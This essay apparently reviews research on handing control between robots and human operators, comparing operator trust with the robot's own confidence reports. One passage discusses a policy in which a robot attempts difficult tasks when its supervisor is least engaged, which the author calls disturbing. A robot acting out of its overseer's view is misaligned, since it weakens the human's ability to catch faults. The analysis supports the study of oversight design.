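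Another experiment by the Colorado group offers some evidence that operators make better choices when the robot reports its confidence. Israelsen and colleagues had 255 online participants play the dispatcher for the doughnut truck. Participants saw a map of each delivery and either approved or cancelled it. They earned money for deliveries that arrived, paid a heavy penalty for approving one that the gang intercepted, and paid a light one for cancelling. Some saw the outcome score in words, some saw the solver-quality score, some saw both, and some saw neither.

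Participants who saw both scores performed significantly better than the other groups, completing more deliveries on average. They probably did so by making better choices, since approving everything would have led to heavy losses. Their trust in the truck was only slightly higher. Israelsen and colleagues interpret this small difference as a sign that the reports gave people reasonable expectations of a truck with a difficult job, rather than raising trust just by being present. That is plausible, but a small rise can't by itself show that trust reached the right level. The dispatchers couldn't drive the truck, so the experiment tested decisions about when to call off a task, not when to take it over.

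*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports a flight-simulator study of 30 instructor pilots who used a decision aid to detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other half also saw its confidence change during the flight. Pilots who saw the changing confidence had fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy better. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. Pilots who just obeyed the aid would have had no reason to do that, so these reversals are better evidence of improved judgment than a change in who has control would be.

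In *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust* (2013), Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues asked people to supervise a robot whose reliability dropped during some runs. Showing them the robot's confidence changed how they divided control with the robot, independently of their trust in it. A confidence display can therefore affect reliance without first changing trust, which fits Lee and See's account.

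Ingram and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, found that showing people a classifier's confidence did not raise their trust. This doesn't mean the display failed, because if the classifier is often wrong, a display that helps people notice this should lower their trust. A rise would suggest that they were relying on the classifier too much.

### What a false report costs

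The running example shows how much harm obeying the report can do. With a reliable person ($q=0.95$), an attentive operator who took over in 70% of the hard situations and 10% of the easy ones had an expected loss of about $0.062L$. Suppose this operator now receives a confidence report. An accurate report is low in every hard situation and high in every easy one. A random report, like those in the grid world, is "bad" or "very bad" 40% of the time, regardless of the situation.

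| How the operator uses the report | Expected loss, accurate report | Expected loss, random report |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | $0.062L$ | $0.062L$ |
| Follows it half the time and otherwise uses their own judgment | $0.049L$ | $0.081L$ |
| Always follows it | $0.036L$ | $0.100L$ |

Always following the random report raises the loss by more than half, even though the report contains no information, because the operator then ignores what they can see. The operator's takeover rates in hard and easy situations differ by 60 percentage points, so always following a report reduces the loss only if the report separates the two kinds of situation by a wider margin. For an operator with no view of the ground, following a random report does not raise the loss in this example, since it would be $0.100L$ either way.

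When the person is less reliable ($q=0.80$), following the random report leads to an expected loss of $0.160L$, compared with $0.100L$ if the robot always drove, so the design would do better without the report.

Confidence reports can be worse than random, because a robot with a flawed model may be most confident where it has missed a hazard. An obedient operator who has heard that the ground ahead has collapsed would still let the robot drive on if it reported "very good" confidence. If reports were low in every easy situation and high in every hard one, following them would raise the loss to $0.164L$. A complete reversal is unlikely, but conditions the robot's developers didn't anticipate push its reports in that direction.

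Obeying the robot's report can still be reasonable, because an operator who can see little, as in the grid world, may have no better guide. But an operator who obeys every report no longer provides an independent check, so the system's safety depends on the robot's self-assessment. The outcome is much the same as letting the robot decide, except that it takes longer because the person has to read the display.

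### Reports that change during the task

The 2022 reports gave the robot's confidence before it set off, and Conlon and colleagues warn that such reports can become outdated during longer or more complex tasks. To prevent this, their method has the robot reassess its confidence when something unexpected happens.

In their 2024 paper, Conlon and colleagues demonstrated the method with a person supervising a live wheeled robot. The robot had to reach a goal within 100 seconds, and the time it spent assessing itself counted towards the limit. Each of the 10 runs went roughly as follows:

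1. The robot set off under its own control, with high confidence.
2. A cardboard box blocked its path. The robot's camera detected the box, the robot stopped, and the software added the box to its model.
3. The robot's position no longer matched the predictions, which triggered a new assessment. The robot reported "very bad confidence".
4. The supervisor took over, steered around the box and returned control.
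5. The robot reassessed the rest of the route and reported "very good confidence", and the supervisor let it finish by itself.

The reports changed when they should have, and they helped with both handoffs, including the one back to the robot. But the supervisor was the first author, who knew that the robot couldn't get around the box by itself. Even without a report, a supervisor would probably have noticed a robot standing still in front of a box. The runs show that the method works on a real machine, but they give little evidence of how other people would use it. Conlon and colleagues call them a proof of concept and say that full studies with participants are still needed.

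Updating reports also takes time. In the same paper's simulation tests, the check for surprise took 0.003 seconds on average, but a full reassessment took 46 seconds. A moving vehicle would have passed or hit the hazard before the operator saw a new report. Until then, an operator who follows the reports would keep acting on the old one. A display could avoid this by removing the old confidence report as soon as the check detects a surprise.

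Conlon and colleagues suggest that operators might respond to intermediate confidence without taking over. "Fair" confidence could be a cue to watch the robot more closely. This would suit operators with other work to do, because it would direct their attention to the robot before they had to act. In the 2022 experiment, though, participants treated "fair" much like "good", so operators would probably need training to use it this way.

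*Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes a later experiment in which 21 people worked with a live ground robot that predicted its competence before exploring an area and updated the prediction on the way. The researchers wanted to know whether this would help participants balance attention between the robot and other tasks, but the project's page gives no results. Israelsen and colleagues mention a study on robot hardware, in which participants could see the physical consequences of success and failure. They say its findings were similar to those of the delivery experiment but give no figures.

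Busy operators have the most to gain from updated confidence reports, but they are also the least able to notice when the reports are wrong. To test whether the reports improve these operators' decisions or the operators simply obey them, an experiment would have to include some false reports and give participants information that contradicted them, such as a hazard visible on camera but missing from the robot's model. If participants overruled the false reports and followed the accurate ones, the reports would be improving their decisions, but if they followed both, they would benefit only as long as the robot's estimate stayed accurate.

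## Replacing trust or combining it with self-assessment

If the robot is confident and the operator trusts it, the robot drives whether the handoff is based on trust or self-assessment. If the robot is unsure and the operator distrusts it, the person drives in either case. The robot and the operator can both be wrong, for example about a crater that neither has detected, but choosing one signal over the other wouldn't help. The argument for replacing trust with self-assessment therefore depends on the cases where the two disagree, when the operator distrusts a confident robot or trusts an unsure one.

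### When the robot and the operator disagree

Suppose mud covers part of the ground vehicle's laser scanner and the software reads the covered part as open ground. The vehicle reports 95% confidence, but its real chance of getting through is 40%. On the camera feed, the operator sees it scrape past two boulders without slowing down, and stops trusting it. With the reliable person from the running example ($q=0.95$, $c=0.05L$), the expected loss is $0.60L$ if the vehicle stays in control and $0.10L$ if the person takes over. If self-assessment had fully replaced trust, the vehicle would keep driving, because nothing in its own data looks wrong.

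The opposite disagreement occurs when the vehicle has succeeded in 49 of its last 50 runs, then reaches loose ground and correctly reports 58% confidence. If the operator's trust equals the vehicle's success rate so far, it is 98%. After ten attempts on loose ground, four of them failures, trust is still $55/60\approx92\%$, too high to trigger a handoff at the 0.90 threshold. Each of those attempts has an expected loss of $0.42L$, compared with $0.10L$ for a handoff.

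Real people may react more sharply to failures than a running average does, but *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) reports a similar lag. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and chose at each checkpoint whether to look for potholes themselves or let the drone do it. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% of the time once a thunderstorm began. The picture darkened, and an indicator that was always on the screen showed the drop in reliability. Participants who got no other warning inspected 15% of the checkpoints by hand before the storm and 22% during it, not a significant change. Manual inspections during the storm were right more than 80% of the time.

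Shared control has the same two problems. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) compares two operators. One is distracted and steers towards an obstacle that only the robot has detected, while the other responds to something the robot has missed. A safeguard that ignores apparently unsafe commands protects the first operator but blocks the second. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) ties the robot's share of control to its calibrated confidence, and measures how much authority the robot keeps while its commands conflict with the person's. Low robot authority would be good when there is mud on the scanner but bad when the operator is distracted, so the measure can't show by itself whether the right party prevailed.

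The table shows who would drive in each disagreement under six rules.

| Rule | Confident robot, distrusting operator | Unsure robot, trusting operator |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment alone decides | Robot | Person |
| Trust alone decides | Person | Robot |
| Self-assessment decides, and the operator can overrule it | Robot, until the operator takes over | Person, unless the operator gives control back |
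| Either party's doubt gives the person control | Person | Person |
| The person gets control only if both have doubts | Robot | Robot |
| Self-assessment sets the level of autonomy, and trust sets how the robot explains or asks | Robot, which asks what is wrong | Person, after a more explicit warning |

### The case for each rule

Replacing trust with self-assessment makes most sense when the operator knows little about the present situation. A remote assistant who shares responsibility for dozens of cars has no informed opinion about the one approaching a junction. The assistant's trust comes from the fleet's general record, so it is the same at this junction as at the last. If that trust influenced control, control would vary between assistants for reasons unrelated to the road. The robot's estimate at least responds to the junction, and engineers can test and improve it. This argument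 fails in the scanner case, where the operator has information about the situation that the robot lacks.

Letting the operator overrule the robot deals with the scanner case, and the operator's distrust doesn't have to be right very often for this to pay. Taking over from the vehicle with the muddy scanner saves $0.60L-0.10L=0.50L$. A false handoff in an easy situation wastes $0.08L$, as before. If $x$ is the share of takeovers in which the operator has noticed a real fault of this kind, overruling pays when

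$$0.50x>0.08(1-x),\quad\text{that is, when}\quad x>0.14.$$

So the operator can be wrong six times out of seven and roughly break even. With the less reliable person ($q=0.80$), the saving falls to $0.35L$ and the waste rises to $0.23L$, so the operator has to be right about 40% of the time to break even. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) offers some support from tasks without robots. The person was right and the AI wrong in relatively few cases, but those were the cases where human judgment was hardest to replace.

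This rule works only if somebody is watching, which is least likely after a long run of successes. A trusting operator can also use the rule to send the robot back onto the loose ground when its self-assessed confidence is low.

Giving the operator control whenever either the operator or the robot has doubts closes that gap, because the operator's trust can't override the robot's doubt. This rule handles both disagreements in the examples above correctly. However, it causes more handoffs, many of them unnecessary, and the next set of calculations shows when these outweigh the rule's benefits.

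The last rule in the table uses each signal for the purpose it suits best. Self-assessment estimates whether the robot will succeed, and trust helps predict how the operator will react. A trusting operator is probably not looking at the screen, so an unsure robot should warn them early and say what the problem is. A distrusting operator may know something the robot doesn't, so a confident robot should ask what it is. The robot's autonomy then doesn't change with the operator's mood. In the scanner case, however, asking helps only if the answer can change who drives, so this rule also needs a way for the operator to take over.

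### Combining two imperfect signals

Suppose that the robot's self-assessment and the operator's trust are equally good. Each misses 30% of the needed handoffs and falsely flags 10% of the other cases, and their errors are independent. If either doubt is enough for a handoff, the system misses one only when both signals miss it:

$$0.3\times0.3=9\%.$$

If either signal can trigger a handoff, the system avoids a false handoff only when neither signal raises a false flag, so the false-handoff rate is $1-0.9\times0.9=19\%$. If a handoff requires both signals, the system misses $1-0.7\times0.7=51\%$ of necessary handoffs, and the false-handoff rate is $0.1\times0.1=1\%$.

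Which rule is better depends on the person who would take over. The last two columns of the table apply these rates to the running example, in which one situation in five is hard.

| What triggers a handoff | Missed | False | Expected loss, $q=0.95$ | Expected loss, $q=0.80$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal alone | 30% | 10% | $0.062L$ | $0.095L$ |
| Either signal | 9% | 19% | $0.054L$ | $0.104L$ |
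| Both signals together | 51% | 1% | $0.069L$ | $0.085L$ |

Acting on either doubt is the best of the three rules when the operator is alert but the worst when the operator is distracted. In that case it is slightly worse than never handing over, which has a loss of $0.100L$, and requiring both doubts is the best rule, even though it misses half the hard situations. Acting on either doubt also raises the share of situations that end in a handoff from 22% to 33%, which could overload an alert operator.

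Adding a much weaker signal to self-assessment can increase the expected loss. If the operator's trust misses 50% of the needed handoffs and falsely flags 30% of other cases, handing off whenever either the operator or the robot doubts the robot's competence misses 15% and falsely flags 37%. Even with the reliable person, the expected loss is then $0.069L$, compared with $0.062L$ for self-assessment alone. This is the best quantitative argument for replacing trust, but it depends on trust being a poor signal, and nobody has measured trust against self-assessment on the same trials.

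### When the operator's trust follows the display

The 9% figure assumes the two signals fail independently. They won't if the operator's trust depends on the confidence the robot reports. Suppose the operator adopts the robot's report in a share $k$ of cases and judges independently in the rest. Handing off when either signal shows doubt then misses a share $0.09+0.21k$ of the needed handoffs and falsely flags $0.19-0.09k$ of the other cases. At $k=0.5$, it misses 19.5% and falsely flags 14.5%, so half of the reduction in missed handoffs is lost. At $k=1$, the operator's trust only repeats the robot's estimate, and the rates return to the 30% and 10% of a single signal. Requiring both signals to show doubt loses its advantage in the same way.

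Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, provide evidence that a machine's confidence affects people's own. They asked 270 people to predict whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI that was right 80% of the time and reported an average confidence of 80.4%, and 40 alone again. In the middle stage, they stated their confidence in each prediction before seeing the AI's. Their average confidence still moved closer to the AI's, and it remained closer in the last stage, although they had become no more accurate. Immediate feedback on whether their answers were right weakened the shift, and people who got it showed no significant lasting change.

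The study measured people's confidence in themselves rather than their trust in the machine. No group went through all three stages without the AI, so practice may explain some of the shift in self-confidence. But an operator deciding whether to take over weighs trust against self-confidence, and a shift in either makes the decision more dependent on the robot's report.

People can then mistake the overlap for confirmation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the AI's signal as independent of their own when the two share information, and so counts the shared information twice. An operator makes this mistake if they feel sure because the display showed "very good" and then take the display's agreement as further evidence.

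Fog can mislead both the camera and the operator, so their errors can overlap even when the display isn't the cause. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives a limit on this overlap for teams that combine answers according to confidence. If the person and the machine are each right 80% of the time, combining their answers can help only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.8. The limit gets stricter as both become more accurate.

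Combining the robot's self-assessment with the operator's judgment works better when each tends to be right where the other is wrong than when their errors are independent. If the operator caught every needed handoff that the robot missed, handing off whenever either had doubts would miss none. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that when the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the person's, a decision-maker can find strategies that guarantee an improvement. For handoffs, this favours giving the operator a source of information that the robot doesn't use, such as a separate camera, and asking for the operator's judgment before showing the robot's score.

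### Robots that consider trust before asking for help

Some systems already use both trust and self-assessment. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) studied a simulated robot arm on wheels that collects objects from grocery shelves. For each object, the robot can try by itself or ask the supervisor to steer the arm. The supervisor can also interrupt an attempt. The team scores 3 points if the robot succeeds, 1 if it asks for help, 0 if the supervisor interrupts and −4 if the robot fails.

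The robot succeeds 97% of the time with unobstructed objects and 75% of the time when something blocks the direct path. An uninterrupted attempt at an obstructed object is worth $0.75\times3-0.25\times4=1.25$ points on average, slightly more than asking. But the supervisor may not allow it. From the behaviour of 33 people, the researchers estimated that a supervisor with high trust lets such an attempt continue 94% of the time, and one with low trust 43% of the time. If $b$ is the probability that trust is high, trying beats asking when

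$$1.25\,(0.43+0.51b)>1,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad b>0.73.$$

The planner looks further ahead than this, but its threshold is also about 0.73. Below that threshold, the robot asks for help with obstructed objects, but it always tries the unobstructed ones.

Trust matters here only because the robot is good enough to leave alone. With a chance of success $p$, an uninterrupted attempt is worth $7p-4$ points, which is more than 1 only if $p$ is above 0.71. If we ignore effects on later trust, the robot should ask whenever $p$ is below that, no matter how much the supervisor trusts it. A system built this way checks its self-assessment before considering trust, and it would give up control on the loose ground.

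In a test with 18 people, the median score was 84 with the trust-aware policy and 69 with one that ignored trust and never asked for help. This comparison slightly favors the trust-aware policy. The researchers estimated that never asking was barely better than always asking for help with obstructed objects, and that always asking would have an expected score of about 76. Some of the gain may therefore come from asking at all rather than from asking when trust is low. Trust ratings were also higher after the trust-aware policy. The researchers suggest that asking for help can repair low trust, but they estimate the chance of this at 0.13 per request, with a standard error of 0.17.

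In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) gave the supervisor a second task, keeping a cursor inside a moving ball. They fitted a model to data from 11 people and found that supervisors were less likely to interrupt the robot when they were more engaged in the tracking task. Under the resulting policy, the robot asks for help with an obstructed object when engagement is low, because the supervisor is probably watching it and about to interrupt. When engagement is high, the robot asks only if trust is low, and the more engaged the supervisor is, the less trust the robot needs to proceed without asking. In a test with five people, the median score was 65.75, compared with 57 for a robot that never asked, and there were 16 interruptions instead of 23.

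Five people are too few to establish the benefit. The policy is also disturbing because it makes the robot attempt hard objects when nobody is looking. That is reasonable if the robot succeeds 75% of the time, which the researchers knew because they had set the rate themselves. A robot with an undetected fault would follow the same policy using the wrong success rate, when the supervisor was least likely to notice.

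### Warnings that depend on the operator's trust

Trust can also determine what the robot tells the operator. Okamura and Yamada's software treats leaving an inspection to the drone when a person would do it better as a sign of overtrust, and it displays a warning after repeated signs. In the thunderstorm, people who saw the message "This choice might not be a good idea" inspected 63% of the checkpoints by hand, compared with 22% for those who got no warning. They were also significantly better at telling roads with potholes from roads without. Their overall accuracy was 72% against 60%, but the differences in accuracy among the groups were not significant.

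The constant reliability display had given everyone the same information, so the message's timing and wording seem to have made the difference. But the software's estimate of the drone's reliability came from the researchers, who controlled the weather. If the estimate had been wrong, the same message would have steered people away from a drone that was working well.

Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, proposed Pred-RC, a system that decides when to show a person an AI's confidence. Participants could read the distorted characters in an image themselves or leave the image to the AI. For each image, Pred-RC predicts how likely the person is to choose the AI with and without seeing its confidence, and compares both figures with the AI's chance of success. In one case, the AI had an 85% chance of success, and Pred-RC predicted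 a 66% chance that the person would choose it with the cue and 35% without. Pred-RC showed the cue, and the person chose the AI. In a test with 52 people, showing fewer cues had little effect on how well people's choices matched the AI's successes when Pred-RC selected the cues, but the match got worse when cues were withheld at random.

Matching reliance to the chance of success is an odd target for a handoff, though. If the robot's chance is above the threshold, the operator should leave it in control every time, so doing so 85% of the time is too little. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that their method also leaves out the person's own ability. A version for handoffs would show the cue when the operator seemed likely to make the wrong choice under the threshold rule.

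A robot can also teach the operator its limits before they matter. In *Getting to Know One Another*, Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020) gave a robot the success rate of each of its actions and had it keep an estimate of what the person believes about those rates. The planner's reward favors actions that bring the person's belief closer to the truth, such as demonstrating that the robot can't pick up a certain item. Experiments in simulation and with 28 people showed higher task scores and some evidence of higher trust. Here, too, the robot combines its self-assessment with an estimate of the operator's beliefs to decide what to communicate.

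### Equal accuracy, different self-assessment

An experiment at HRL Laboratories held a machine's accuracy constant and changed only how well it judged whether its answers were right. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, asked 16 people to label images together with two classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "airplane" and "deer". Both classifiers were right 80% of the time. One used the probability of its chosen label as its confidence, while the other had a second network trained to predict whether the label was correct.

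Each person worked through 50 images with each classifier. The classifier indicated whether it needed help, and the person had five seconds to decide whether to supply the label. The screen then showed the classifier's label and confidence, and the person rated their trust. In the first round, with eight people, the classifier requested help when its confidence was below a threshold that started at 50%. The threshold fell by five points when the person ignored a request and rose by five when they helped without one. In the second round, with eight others, a model used the classifier's confidence and the person's predicted trust to determine when to request help.

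The first round gave these averages:

| | Label probability | Learned self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary takeovers | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Machine errors that the person let through | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Trust was about 34% higher with learned self-assessment in the first round and about 52% higher in the second. The differences in trust, reliance and team accuracy were statistically significant in both rounds.

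At 80% accuracy, the classifier mislabels about 10 of 50 images. So in the first round, people working with the better self-assessment missed about 24% of the needed takeovers and took over unnecessarily in about 10% of the other cases. People working with label probabilities missed about 48% and took over unnecessarily in about 23%. Better self-assessment reduced both kinds of error, which changing the threshold alone would not normally do. Trust also rose without an increase in overreliance. Ingram and colleagues had found no rise in trust when a classifier displayed its confidence, and Warmsley and her colleagues suspect this was because the display used label probabilities.

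The trust ratings are also relevant to the third premise. Two machines with the same accuracy received very different ratings, so trust was not simply a prediction of how often the machine would be right. People seem to have rated a machine higher when it asked at the right times.

The experiment doesn't show that combining the signals is better than using self-assessment alone, because both classifiers adapted to the person's behaviour or predicted trust in every version. The comparison therefore isolates the quality of the self-assessment. The sample was also small, and all the participants were HRL engineers and scientists with experience of AI. The researchers worked for HRL too and have a pending patent application for the technology. There was no robot, the images were clear, and people who took over were almost always right, which removes most of the difficulty in the fourth premise.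 Participants also saw the machine's result after every image, which an operator with other work to do would not.

### Who trusts the assessment?

Critics of replacing trust with self-assessment can object that somebody still has to decide whether to trust the robot's confidence score. One of Fukuchi and Yamada's participants said the confidence rate didn't seem reliable. The researchers suggest adding further cues to show people how far to trust the original ones, but an operator could also question whether to trust the added cues.

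Engineers can compare a robot's self-assessments with actual outcomes, so the chain of questions ends with a result instead of another opinion. The decision about whether to rely on the assessment also moves from an operator who has only seconds to people with time and data. This is a substantial gain, and it answers the objection in conditions where the robot has a long record.

The record has to be long. If a robot reports 99% confidence on 300 runs and none fails, the data are just enough to rule out a failure rate above 1% at the usual 95% level. The record also has to include runs on which the robot was unsure but kept control, because after a handoff no one can observe how the run would have ended under the robot's control.

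No record includes conditions that have not yet occurred, such as the first time mud covers the scanner. Warmsley and colleagues concede that no known method can guarantee accurate self-assessment when a complex system meets a novel situation, and they call for human oversight in high-risk uses. The objection therefore still holds outside the tested conditions, where people must again use their own judgment to decide whether to rely on the score.

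The same test can apply to the operator. A fleet owner can log every overrule, inspect the vehicle afterwards and replay the interrupted run to estimate what the vehicle would have done. If fewer than one in seven of a reliable operator's overrules in the running example uncovered a serious fault, the overrules would cost more than they saved. The owner would then have a reason to restrict them that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the robot.
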